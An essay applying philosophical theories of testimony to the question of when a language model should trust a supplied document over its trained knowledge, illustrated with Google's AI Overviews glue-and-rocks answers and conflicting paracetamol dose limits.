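# When a language model should believe a document over its own knowledge: the epistemology of testimony as a guide

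## When a document contradicts what a language model has stored

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of it. It often has a document to draw on when it answers questions, such as a web page found by a search tool or a file attached by the user. Sometimes the document contradicts what the model learned in training, and the answer has to follow one, the other or neither. Philosophers have studied the human version of this problem for centuries in the epistemology of testimony, which asks when a person may believe something because somebody else said it. Their answers can serve as a standard for language models.

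A well-known failure of this kind occurred in May 2024, when Google had just given all its US users AI Overviews, a feature that places a machine-written summary above the ordinary search results. People who asked how to make cheese stick to pizza read that they could use "non-toxic glue" (BBC, *Glue pizza and eat rocks*). Fortune (2024) reported that the suggested amount was about an eighth of a cup, mixed into the sauce. Another overview, on how many rocks to eat, cited geologists at UC Berkeley for the advice that "you should eat at least one small rock per day" (The Journal, 2024).

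Google's blog post about the affair, *AI Overviews*, traces both answers to web pages, so the model had not made them up. The answer about glue came from a discussion forum, and the one about rocks came from a satirical article, originally in The Onion, that had reappeared on the site of a geological software firm. Almost nobody writes seriously about eating rocks, so the search had very little else to find. Google added that some of the worst screenshots in circulation were fakes, and that in its own tests the overviews were about as accurate as its older search snippets. The BBC remarked that nobody knows how many answers were right, since correct answers are less entertaining to share. The episode therefore shows how such errors can happen, but not how often they do.

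*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) opens with the same two answers and adds that the model "knew better". The model very likely could have answered correctly without the search results, but this is an inference, because outsiders saw only what it wrote when it had them.

### Stored knowledge and supplied context

A model acquires its knowledge in training. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in future. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a good deal about the world, because facts help the model predict factual text. The weights don't list these facts in a readable form, so a working definition of stored knowledge is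 what the model can answer from its trained weights alone, with no document supplied. This knowledge becomes dated because the weights don't change until developers train the model again.

Supplied context is the text a model is given when it answers, and it does not change the model's weights. The document, the user's question and the developer's instructions form one long sequence of tokens, and the model computes each word of its answer from the whole sequence. Markers can show where the document begins and ends, but not whether it is true.

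Retrieval-augmented generation, which Pham Van and Tran credit to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, automatically supplies a language model with documents. A search component ranks passages from the web or a company's files by how well they fit the question, then copies the best few into the context. The model writes its answer from the question and the passages together. AI Overviews work in roughly this way. Retrieval is useful because a document can be newer than the model's training, private, or too obscure for the weights to have retained.

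The method assumes that the retrieved text is more reliable than what the model has stored. That is often true, but a passage can fit a question perfectly and still be false, like the satirical article. Relying on what the model has stored can also produce many errors. When Pham Van and Tran asked one recent model factual questions without giving it any documents, it was right on 43.4% and wrong on 44.6%.

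### A limit of 4 g and a limit of 3 g

A language model might have stored 4 g as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult and be given a document that lists it as 3 g.

Both figures are real. The US drug regulator, the FDA, sets the limit at 4,000 mg in 24 hours for adults and children of 12 and over in *Acetaminophen*, its page on paracetamol. Britain's NHS allows the same total, eight 500 mg tablets, in *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026. The page for Tylenol, an American brand, limits adults to six of its 500 mg caplets, or 3,000 mg, in 24 hours unless a doctor directs otherwise, but the liver warning further down gives the figure as 4,000 mg.

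A reader who knew none of this, and had only a remembered figure of 4 g and a document that gave 3 g, would have several explanations to consider. Someone may have misprinted the number. Such errors do reach patients. In 2024 the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, issued a *Class 4 Medicines Defect Information* notice about Kent Pharma's effervescent paracetamol because the leaflet gave the sodium in a full day's tablets as 438 mg instead of 3,504 mg, which is eight times as much.

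Or the document may reflect newer guidance. NEJM Clinician (2011) reported that Johnson & Johnson was cutting the daily maximum for Extra Strength Tylenol from eight pills to six to lower the risk of overdose, in line with a 2009 recommendation from an FDA working group. But a newer limit isn't necessarily the one to believe, since the FDA's and the NHS's pages still give a daily maximum of 4 g fifteen years later. The document may also be out of date. Another notice from the regulator, the MHRA's *Class 4 Medicines Defect Information* (2024) on Dawa Limited's tablets, describes packs sent out with an old leaflet that lacked current information on a dangerous interaction with the antibiotic flucloxacillin.

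The two figures may also concern different things. Tylenol's limit applies to one product, for people treating themselves. The NHS notes that adults who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose, so a leaflet for such patients could list a 3 g limit without contradicting the other figure.

Finally, the source may benefit from a particular answer. A firm that sells a rival painkiller gains if paracetamol looks dangerous at ordinary doses. It is harder to tell which answer would benefit a firm that sells paracetamol, since a lower dose limit would reduce sales but might also reduce lawsuits.

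If the document's 3 g is a misprint, the model should keep 4 g. If regulators have revised the figure, it should switch to 3 g. If the two figures refer to different products, it should keep both and record which product each applies to. If the source has a stake in the figure, the model should probably look for a second opinion. The model can't tell which of these cases it is in from the figure of 3 g alone.

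### Documents as testimony

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else. In philosophy, the word has no special connection with courts. It covers any statement by someone else, spoken or written, that a person takes as a reason to believe what it says.

A paracetamol leaflet seems to fit, except that nobody wrote it for a language model. This would matter a great deal on the assurance view of testimony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out. The view distinguishes telling somebody something from merely uttering a sentence. A speaker who tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open invites the friend to trust her and in effect gives a guarantee, which at least partly supports the friend's belief. Defenders of the view argue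 that a guarantee is not evidence, because nobody can give one by accident, whereas a fingerprint left in the shop by accident is still evidence that its owner was there. If the leaflet's writers gave an assurance, they gave it to patients, so on this view a model that reads the leaflet has received none.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's eavesdropper objection suggests that this loss is harmless. Suppose that Evelyn overhears the remark about the ice cream shop without either friend knowing. She has the same background information about the speaker as the friend does, is as good at judging what people say, and has no more reason for doubt. The friend's belief seems no better than hers, so the assurance seems to add nothing. A model with a retrieved page is in Evelyn's position. A defender could reply that the assurance gives the friend a right to complain if the shop turns out to be shut.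 Perhaps so, but that right does not make the shop any likelier to be open, and a reader of a dosage leaflet needs information that is likely to be true.

Lackey's own definition of testimony covers such readers because it distinguishes two kinds. Speaker testimony occurs when someone performs an act of communication and reasonably intends it to convey the information that *p*, at least partly through its content. Hearer testimony occurs when a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey that *p* through its content, whatever the speaker intended. A leaflet can therefore be testimony for a model even if the people who wrote it never thought of that model.

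The word "reasonably" does some work here. The writer of the article about rocks did not intend to inform anyone that rocks are good to eat, so it was not speaker testimony to that effect. Nor could a reader who recognised the satire reasonably have taken it that way. On this definition AI Overviews went wrong before any question of trust arose, by treating as a report something that was not one. (The copy on the software firm's site is a slightly harder case, because the masthead that would have given the joke away was gone.)

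Stored knowledge has the same kind of origin as the leaflet. No model has treated a patient or measured liver damage. A model has stored the 4 g figure because developers trained it on labels, textbooks and websites where people had written it. During the glue affair, Digital Trends noted that the forum site Reddit had recently signed a $60 million deal letting Google train models on its posts, and suggested that this might explain the answer. Google attributes the answer to what the search retrieved, which fits the way the product works. The same forum joke could have come in through either the weights or the context, and coming through the weights would not have made it more credible.

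So when a model has stored 4 g and a document gives 3 g, both figures are testimony. The stored figure comes from many older statements, whose authors and dates the model can seldom recover, while the document's figure is a single statement whose author and date may be on the page. Someone who remembers 4 g from a textbook, but not which textbook, is in much the same position. The number of older statements supports the stored figure only to the extent that they were independent, since a thousand websites that copied one label provide little more evidence than the label itself. Some of what a model can do doesn't depend on testimony. For example, it can check a sum by working it out.

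### Credence and defeaters

It is disputed whether language models believe things in the full sense that people do. This discussion requires only that a model can give one answer more probability than another, and can rely on one of them when it gives advice.

A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability. Before reading the document, a reasoner might have a credence of 0.95 that the limit is 4 g, with 0.05 for all other figures combined. Afterwards, it might have 0.70 for 4 g, 0.28 for 3 g and 0.02 for the rest. These numbers are illustrative, and the philosophical views disagree about how far the credences should move.

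A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. For example, a patient who has accepted 3 g from a leaflet then finds 4,000 mg on the regulator's page. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the support for the claim is unreliable, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. In one of Lackey's cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an eye doctor tells Persia that the drops he has just given her will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She walks out and sees a badger in the parking lot. The warning is not evidence against a badger being there, and in the story there is one, but it gives her a reason not to rely on her eyes. Similarly, news that a printer had scrambled the numbers in a batch of leaflets would give the patient a reason not to rely on the 3 g figure,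 without showing that it is false.

### What to believe and what to write

A normative model describes how an ideal reasoner would respond to evidence, whereas a descriptive model predicts how people or machines actually respond. A normative model can therefore be correct even if nobody reasons that way.

Pham Van and Tran use a simple scoring rule to decide when a system should answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining to answer 0. If *q* is the probability that the best available answer is right, answering has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so an ideal reasoner answers only when *q* is above one half. With a credence of 0.70 in 4 g, the expected score is 0.4, and the reasoner should say 4 g. These scores are a choice, though, and may be too lenient for drug doses. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead of one, answering has a positive expected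 score only when *q* is above 0.9, so the same reasoner, still at 0.70, should decline.

What to believe and what to write are therefore separate questions, and the answers can differ most when a user asks only for a summary. An accurate summary of the leaflet gives the limit as 3 g, even if the model is almost certain that this is wrong. Someone who asks how many more tablets are safe today, however, wants to know about the drug. Sometimes a good summary also depends on what the model believes. If a leaflet gave the limit as 8 g, a summary that only repeated it could hurt somebody, and a better one would add that regulators set the limit at 4 g. To add that, the model needs a view about the true limit.

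The BBC described AI Overviews as a summary of search results, and the two answers were fairly accurate summaries of what the search had found. But the people reading them had asked a question and wanted it answered correctly.

There are five main views on what the ideal reasoner would believe. According to anti-reductionism, a hearer may believe testimony unless there is reason to doubt it, so there is a presumption in favour of the leaflet's 3 g. According to reductionism, the hearer first needs positive reasons to think the source reliable, and those reasons can't themselves come from testimony. On the Bayesian view, the leaflet is evidence, and how far it should shift the reasoner's credence depends on the source's reliability and the reasoner's prior confidence. On the preemption view, the word of a genuine authority, perhaps a drug regulator on doses, replaces the reader's own reasons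 instead of adding to them. According to the theory of belief revision, which comes from logic, a reasoner who accepts the 3 g should give up as few existing beliefs as possible to accommodate it, starting with those it can most easily do without.

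## Believing a document unless there is reason to doubt it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states anti-reductionism more exactly, as a presumptive right: a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. A defeater is undefeated when nothing has cancelled it. If the patient who learned about the scrambled leaflets then found out that the fault affected a different batch, that would cancel her defeater.

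The philosopher Tyler Burge, whose 1993 paper *Content Preservation* is among the best-known defences of the view, states this right a little differently. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, quotes his Acceptance Principle, on which a person may accept what someone presents as true, if she understands it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to". Reductionists would require evidence that the speaker is reliable, but neither version does, and neither guarantees that the belief is true. Someone who asks a stranger where she grew up and hears "Spokane" is entitled to believe it, even if this normally honest stranger happens to be lying.

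This view appeals partly because people could know very little without it. According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-reductionists hold that the vast knowledge people get from testimony depends on belonging to an epistemic community. A language model depends on such a community even more than a person does.

### Reid's two principles

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Thomas Reid traced trust in testimony to two complementary natural dispositions, a tendency to speak the truth (the principle of veracity) and a tendency to believe what others say (the principle of credulity).

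Reid argues that credulity is a gift of nature. Without it, hearers would be evenly balanced between belief and disbelief until they had evidence that a speaker was truthful. Most people could not find such evidence for even a thousandth of what they hear, and children could learn nothing from anybody. He adds that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in childhood and experience then restrains it.

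This explains why people trust each other, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Reid's followers argue that they are by comparing testimony with perception. People believe there is a chair in the room without first proving that their eyes are reliable, and whatever justifies them in doing so seems to justify them in believing what someone tells them too. Reid himself thought the analogy imperfect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later remark that a hearer relies on a speaker's authority, whereas perception doesn't rely on any such authority.

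For a language model, the argument from childhood applies best to training. A model in training can't check what it reads, and if it could learn only from text that came with proof of its reliability, it would learn almost nothing. A trained model reading a paracetamol leaflet is in a different position, because it already has more information about drugs than most adults ever will. Burge wondered, with some hyperbole, whether anyone over eleven could rely on default acceptance alone.

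The philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out that reliable caretakers shield a young child from bad testimony, so other people do some of the work of spotting reasons to doubt what the child hears. A company protects its model in a similar way when it lets the model read only a vetted library of drug leaflets. A model that searches the open web has much less protection.

The argument relies on a match between speakers' tendency to tell the truth and listeners' tendency to believe them, and this is its weakest part when applied to web pages. Most people who write about drug doses presumably try to get them right. But some pages are advertisements or jokes, and others are written by programs, which have no natural tendency to tell the truth, only whatever accuracy their developers trained into them. Alvin Plantinga, who agrees with much in Reid, holds that testimony counts as evidence only because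 the human design plan includes trusting others, in an environment where speakers generally tell the truth. If he is right, the presumption in favor of testimony doesn't automatically extend to a language model, which has a different design and a different environment.

### Coady's Martians

C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that testimony must be mostly reliable wherever people share a language. Visitors to Mars, for example, could learn what the Martians were saying only by watching which sounds they made in which circumstances. If one sound regularly accompanied rain, the visitors would take it to mean rain, assuming that Martians who made it were usually right about the weather. Without that assumption, they could not assign any meanings. A community whose reports were mostly false would therefore have no language that anyone could interpret. Since people do understand each other, most of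 their reports must be true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from Graham. He imagines honest people who interpret one another perfectly well, but whose senses or memories fail them about everything outside their immediate surroundings. They agree about what is in front of them, which seems to be enough to give their words meaning, but they are wrong about most other things. Dose limits are among those other things, so people could use "gram" and "day" correctly all their lives in a world where most published limits were wrong.

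Unlike the visitors learning Martian, a language model learns English mostly from text, and the people who wrote that text had already connected the words with the world. Coady's argument, if it works, applies to those people. It gives a model some reason to think that human writing as a whole isn't hopelessly false, but very little reason to believe a particular page. Machine-written text weakens even the general conclusion, because a program can produce any number of fluent false pages, and readers will still understand them as long as enough people elsewhere use the words correctly.

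### Burge's rational source

Burge's argument is about the single message, so it looks more useful to a reader with only one document. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his summary: "Intelligible affirmation is the face of reason; reason is a guide to truth." Stating that a dose limit is 3 g takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons, so an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. A rational source has senses, memory and powers of inference that mostly yield true beliefs in normal conditions, so rationality is a sign of truth. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, though other evidence can override it.

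The obvious objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. Lying goes against that function even when the liar gains by it, and a hearer may presume that a speaker isn't lying until something suggests otherwise.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that this reasoning supports it. Reason may well have the function of giving each thinker true beliefs, but it doesn't follow that reason also has the function of passing them on, because asserting something is an action, and practical aims govern actions. Having a function also doesn't make something reliable. A rabbit's danger detector may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep the rabbit alive. Much of what people tell each other is what they have seen, and Burge had also given up the claim that perception is necessarily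 reliable in normal conditions. Graham still thinks that speakers are reliable enough to believe by default. But if their reliability is a contingent fact about human social life, it may not extend to web pages.

The argument also assumes that the reader has understood the page. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates two things that Burge's hearer relies on by default: her own understanding and the rationality of her source. Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that understanding itself has parts. Comprehending ordinary words is fast and nearly automatic, whereas recognising irony or a joke takes knowledge of the context. AI Overviews got the context wrong when it used the satirical article about eating rocks, although the article had a rational source and its words were easy to comprehend.

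A machine-written page causes trouble at the first step, because it can be intelligible even if nobody ever judged that the limit is 3 g. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that human and machine outputs look alike but the judgements behind them are formed differently. A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), goes further and argues that people care mainly about the mental activity behind the words they read, and that text from language models, as of 2025, lacks it.

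Burge has a partial reply. He argued in 1998 that mathematicians may take the printout of a computer proof at face value because the program carries out their kind of reasoning for them. Rational people also contributed to a language model's sentences, by writing its training text. But those people may never have affirmed the particular sentence the model produces, and nobody can follow the model's computation the way a programmer can follow a proof checker's.

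Still, it would be odd to deny that people learn things from machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer-generated voice that calls on behalf of a credit card company to report suspicious activity. It is reasonable to believe the call, but presumably because the company has a good record and wants to stop fraud. The presumptive right to believe was supposed to make such positive reasons unnecessary.

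Burge's view has another odd consequence for models. On his account, a way of forming beliefs gives entitlement if it is reliable in normal conditions, which Graham takes to be roughly the conditions in which the ability developed. A hearer who moves into abnormal conditions keeps the entitlement if they have no reason to suspect the change. For a model, normal conditions would presumably be those of its training. If people wrote most of the training text, and the web later filled up with false machine-written pages, an unsuspecting model could still be entitled to believe those pages. Burge regards such beliefs as properly warranted, not merely excusable, but a patient who asks how much paracetamol is safe also needs the answer to come from a source that is reliable now.

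### The blogger and the notebook

The main objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. A reader who knows nothing against the blogger has no defeater, so she has a presumptive right to believe the post, but believing it seems irresponsible.

In Lackey's example, a man lacks even the background knowledge that people have about blogs. On his way home from work, he sees some aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. He has no evidence against the report, but he also has no reason to think that the marks really are English or that the aliens were not being ironic. Lackey concludes that he should not believe the report.

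Anti-reductionists can reply that the man may believe the notebook. Christopher Green, who defends the view, compares the case to perception. Someone in an unfamiliar place seems to see objects through a window, but for all she knows, the window is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green suggests that if she may believe her eyes without first ruling that out, the man may believe the notebook. The comparison persuades only those who think she may believe her eyes, and some caution about windows seems sensible in so strange a place.

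Green also appeals to the law of fraud. Victims can't recover their losses if they had reason to doubt what they were told, but courts don't require them to have had evidence that the other party was honest. This shows that it is workable to let people believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it, but not that the resulting beliefs are likely to be true, since courts may also protect trusting people to discourage liars.

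A retrieved web page usually falls between the blog and the notebook. The model can recognize that the page is in English and has learned a lot about how forums, shops and drug regulators write, but it often has no information about the author.

Goldberg and David Henderson reply to the charge of gullibility by requiring the hearer to be on the lookout for defeaters (reasons to doubt what she is told), not merely to have none. If there had been signs of untrustworthiness, she would have responded to them. Fricker had argued that anyone who accepts a presumptive right to believe speakers must give up any duty to monitor them, but Goldberg and Henderson see no conflict between the right and the duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that, at first glance, the remaining dispute is only about who deserves the label "anti-reductionist".

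Another of Lackey's cases, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why alertness matters even when the speaker is honest. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn's belief is true and comes from someone who knows, but he would have held it despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey argues that Quinn therefore doesn't know that Kevin is moving.

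A tester can find out what a model would have believed if things had been different, which is hard to do with a person. The tester can change the leaflet's 3 g to 30 g, or put the name of a satirical magazine at the top, and ask the same question again. A model that accepts 30 g as readily as 3 g is in Quinn's position, even when the leaflet is right.

### Whether the stored 4 g is already a reason for doubt

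Suppose a model has stored 4 g as the daily limit for paracetamol and reads a leaflet that gives 3 g and has no visible faults. If the stored figure counts as a reason to doubt the leaflet (a "defeater"), the presumption in favour of the leaflet no longer applies when the two figures conflict, which is when the model needs guidance.

There is a good case that a model's own conflicting knowledge counts as a reason to doubt a document. A doxastic defeater is a belief the hearer already has that makes it improper to accept a new one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hearer who is told one thing while believing another that rules it out. She can't just add the new belief, because her beliefs would then be inconsistent. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues more generally that people never accept testimony on a speaker's word alone,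 because their memories and earlier beliefs always help to form the new belief. Smith concludes that anti-reductionists should modify or abandon their view. Something similar holds for a model, since its weights help to determine every word of its answer.

But this answer would also protect false beliefs. A model that had wrongly stored 8 g would have just as much reason to doubt the leaflet, and could ignore the correction because of its own mistake.

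The other answer is that a contrary belief defeats the leaflet only if it is strong enough. The model can't consistently keep both figures, but that doesn't settle which one it should drop. The presumptive right to believe the leaflet lapses only if there is an *undefeated* defeater, and the leaflet might defeat the stored figure, for instance by reporting that regulators had withdrawn it. Burge's wording supports this answer, since it requires the reasons against accepting something to be stronger. He also holds that memory preserves a belief's original warrant and adds none. If a model's storage works like memory in this respect, the 4 g figure is only as well warranted as the labels and textbooks behind it.

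This second answer fits the wording of both principles better, and it lets a model discover that it was wrong. But it means the presumption does little to resolve a conflict. Both figures come from testimony, so the presumption favours both, and the Acceptance Principle provides no way to tell which reasons are stronger. Burge described default acceptance as a starting point. The presumption still implies that a model shouldn't dismiss the leaflet merely because it can't vouch for the author.

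The presumption has more effect when a model has no stored knowledge of the subject, and it can then mislead. It would allow a model to believe the Kent Pharma leaflet, whose sodium figure was too low by a factor of exactly eight, apparently because it gave the amount in one tablet rather than in the daily dose of eight. A model that knew how much sodium one tablet contains would have a defeater, a reason to doubt the figure. If a model could have looked this up but didn't, it may have what epistemologists call a normative defeater, a reason for doubt that it would have had if it had checked as it should have.

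## Believing a document only with reason to trust its source

On the reductionist view, a model should not believe the Kent Pharma leaflet merely because it knows nothing against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and has no undefeated defeater. Those positive reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. Anti-reductionists also accept the condition about defeaters, so the two sides disagree about the positive reasons.

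The main argument for the principle is that people say false things, sometimes on purpose and more often by mistake. Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that if a significant percentage of Fs are not G, nobody should infer that something is G merely because it is an F. A significant percentage of statements are false, so nobody should infer that a statement is true merely because somebody made it. This is hard to deny for a model that receives drug leaflets, advertisements and forum jokes as the same kind of text. The view is called reductionism because it holds that a hearer with good reasons to trust a speaker gets her justification entirely from perception, memory and inference.

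### Hume's argument from experience

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume starts from a general account of testimony. He argues that nothing in a statement itself connects it with the fact it describes. People trust witnesses only because "we are accustomed to find a conformity" between reports and facts, much as they learn from experience that fire consumes wood. In his view, if experience had not shown that people mostly remember well, lean towards the truth and feel shame when caught in a lie, there would be no reason to trust them.

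How much we trust a report should therefore depend on how reliable experience has shown that kind of report to be. Hume's grounds for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they claim, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully. A leaflet that gives 3 g is a single report, and if the maker of a rival painkiller wrote it, that company has an interest in the claim.

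Global reductionism applies Hume's argument to testimony as a whole. A hearer who is told that a friend has a new puppy reasons that most of what people say is true, so the friend probably does have one. But she needs evidence that most of what people say is true, and the obvious way to get it is to ask other people. If she checks Alice's word with Bill and Bill's with Carly, she either ends up relying on Alice again or never finishes checking. Coady found that Hume himself used testimony to support testimony. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume's evidence that reports match the facts comes in several places from other people's observations.

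She could check some of what she is told for herself, but not much. Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. James Van Cleve replies that what matters is the proportion of checks that came out right, not the proportion of beliefs checked. He has seen the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, and thousands of times he has found beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall where somebody said it would be. His point about sampling is fair, but a sample supports conclusions only about things like those in it, so finding beer where someone said it would be is poor evidence that what people say about dose limits is true.

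Tomoji Shogenji's broader reply is that people constantly form expectations from testimony, and each time one comes true, the belief that testimony is reliable gains a little support, even though nobody set out to test it. These small confirmations add up, but they may still not support the figure in question, since a patient who keeps to a 3 g limit and comes to no harm would probably have come to no harm at 4 g either.

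### Fricker's local version

Fricker agrees that the prospects for a global reduction "seem hopeless", because children have to trust other people to acquire a language and a picture of the world. She thinks this does not matter, because a hearer needs reason to trust this speaker about this statement, and a general truth about testimony is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. For example, someone who is notoriously wrong about many things can still be right about what she had for breakfast.

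Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if she makes it sincerely and is competent about its content. Competence here means that if she sincerely asserted the statement, it would be true, so sincerity and competence together guarantee its truth. The hearer has to monitor the speaker for signs that either is missing, with the kind of alertness that Goldberg and Henderson also require. This monitoring is mostly unconscious and much less demanding than a security vetting.

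While she monitors the speaker, the hearer can assume by default that he is sincere. She can assume by default that he is competent only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names or familiar objects in front of them. On anything else, which clearly includes a dose limit, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. An anonymous page that gives 3 g therefore fails Fricker's test, while a manufacturer's leaflet may pass it if the reader knows something about who writes and checks such leaflets.

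A good track record is one reason to trust a speaker, but Fricker prefers an explanation of why the speaker made the claim. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food from the person who had always fed it, until that person killed it. The chicken needed to consider why the person was feeding it. Likewise, a website with a hundred accurate pages may publish the next one because a sponsor paid for it.

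Fricker also holds that the hearer should estimate how trustworthy the speaker is before considering how incredible the claim is, to keep evidence about the speaker separate from other evidence about the claim. A model that ignored this rule could count its stored figure of 4 g twice, first by marking a leaflet as unreliable because it contradicts that figure, and then by citing the leaflet's unreliability as a reason to keep 4 g.

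### Strangers, liars and small children

Critics object that Fricker's demands rule out too much. A traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a stranger the way to her hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Reductionists reply that she knows a good deal about the situation. The older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of this background evidence: lying seldom benefits the liar, liars lose their reputations, and people rarely assert what their hearers would find implausible. An anonymous website has less of this support, because its author may have no reputation to lose and can earn advertising money from a false page.

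Another objection comes from psychology. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on deception detection that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly, and makes beliefs no more sensitive to the truth. If so, the duty to monitor requires effort but brings no benefit. Other philosophers and psychologists read the evidence differently, and the dispute matters less for documents than for conversations. Fricker relied on the idea that a liar's manner often reveals the lie, but a reader of a leaflet can observe only its style. The reader can still check the author's name, the date, and whether the numbers add up. People's weakness at spotting liars does not show that these checks are useless, but it is a reason not to assume that they work.

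Three-year-olds have too little experience to have good reasons for trusting their parents, but they surely learn things from them. Van Cleve accepts that their beliefs therefore have only a pragmatic justification. However, *Entitled to Trust?*, a 2012 paper on children's trust, reports psychological evidence that children tend to believe what they hear but are sensitive from an early age to inaccurate messages and to positive reasons for trusting a speaker.

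Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, argues that the objection, if it works, counts equally against anti-reductionism. Children who can't have reasons for trust can't have reasons for doubt either, so they meet the requirement of having no defeaters only trivially. Likewise, a model that accepts whatever appears in its context has no undefeated doubts about the leaflet, but it too meets the requirement only trivially.

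### A reasoner taught by text

Children can eventually check what they are told against the facts, for example by looking in the fridge, and so can Hume's observer. A model learning from text alone can only compare reports with other reports. Shogenji's small confirmations don't obviously help, because the model's expectations in training are about the next token, and when they come true, they confirm that the model predicts writing well. If every writer had made the same mistake about paracetamol, the model's predictions would have come true just as often.

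Taken literally, the positive-reasons principle leaves a text-trained model with hardly any justified beliefs about drugs. The principle doesn't favour stored knowledge over documents, because the stored figure of 4 g also came from testimony, so a strict reductionist would have the model believe neither that figure nor the document's.

Fricker's version is more lenient than the encyclopedia's principle. She holds that evidence of a speaker's general trustworthiness isn't circular if it doesn't rely on any testimony from that speaker. The hearer may use whatever else she knows, including what she learned from others. A model could therefore judge a leaflet by what it has read elsewhere about drug regulation. Fricker defends this by appealing to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together and that the whole system needs no foundation outside itself. That seems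 right for adults, whose beliefs include a great deal they have seen for themselves. It is less clearly right for a model whose beliefs come almost entirely from text, because they could be coherent and wrong. So it matters whether a model can get any evidence that doesn't come from testimony.

Agreement between texts is the most readily available candidate for a reason to trust a source. When independent witnesses agree, the support comes partly from how unlikely their agreement would be if the claim were false, and not just from each witness's word. If many people who never consulted each other all give a dose limit of 4,000 mg, the figure may be true, but they may also have copied it. Texts can also agree because they repeat the same fiction, such as Sherlock Holmes living at 221B Baker Street. Agreement can strengthen a modest reason for trust but probably can't supply the first one,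 because the witnesses also need some connection with the truth to begin with. Writers who chose dose limits by rolling dice would seldom agree, and when they did, their number would be no more likely to be right.

Calculation works better, but only for claims it can check. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification, where inspecting a proof or a transparent demonstration is enough, from testimony, where the source matters. A model can do a sum, or run code for a longer one, without taking anybody's word for the result. But the paper adds that most of what AI systems encounter is testimony. With the Kent Pharma leaflet, for example, a model still relies on somebody to report how much sodium is in a tablet. Arithmetic can expose an inconsistency within a page, but the model still has to interpret it. The two limits on Tylenol's page differ, for example, but neither is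 a misprint.

Tools and images can give a model evidence that isn't testimony. A thermometer doesn't assert anything, so its reading isn't testimony, and a model connected to a laboratory balance could weigh a tablet. But a search tool returns pages that people wrote, and a photograph of a leaflet shows only what the leaflet's authors wrote. The model also depends on its developers' description of what each tool measures, though this is perhaps no worse than a person's dependence on the manual. The larger difficulty is that no balance or camera can measure a safe daily dose, which takes studies of many patients.

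A model can also observe how often a source is right. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read a 20-week log of two villagers' river forecasts and chose to consult the better forecaster in 96–100% of trials. The log came in the prompt, so the models still had to trust whoever wrote it. A model that checked the forecasts against a river gauge would have the kind of evidence Hume had in mind. A model could check a health website's unit conversions, but a writer who converts units correctly may still copy an obsolete dose limit.

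### Hybrid views

Several philosophers require some positive reasons for believing testimony, but fewer than a strict reductionist would. One such view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to a 1995 paper by Fricker, is that adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, while young children need only have no reason to doubt it. If training is like a model's childhood, the model may justifiably keep the beliefs it acquired then and use them to assess later documents, so it isn't forced to believe nothing. But those beliefs are only as good as the training, for which the developers who selected the text are responsible.

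Lackey's view, which she calls dualism, sets one requirement for the hearer and another for the speaker. The hearer must have enough positive reason that trusting the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker's statement must be reliable. Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, retells her case for the second requirement. Fred knows that Helen can be trusted, and Helen tells him that Pauline is reliable on birds. Pauline then tells him something about the albatross, but Helen was wrong about her, and Pauline doesn't know what she is talking about. Fred had good reasons, but Lackey denies that they justify his belief, even if what Pauline said is true. A model that trusts a page because a usually reliable search engine ranked it first could easily be in Fred's position.

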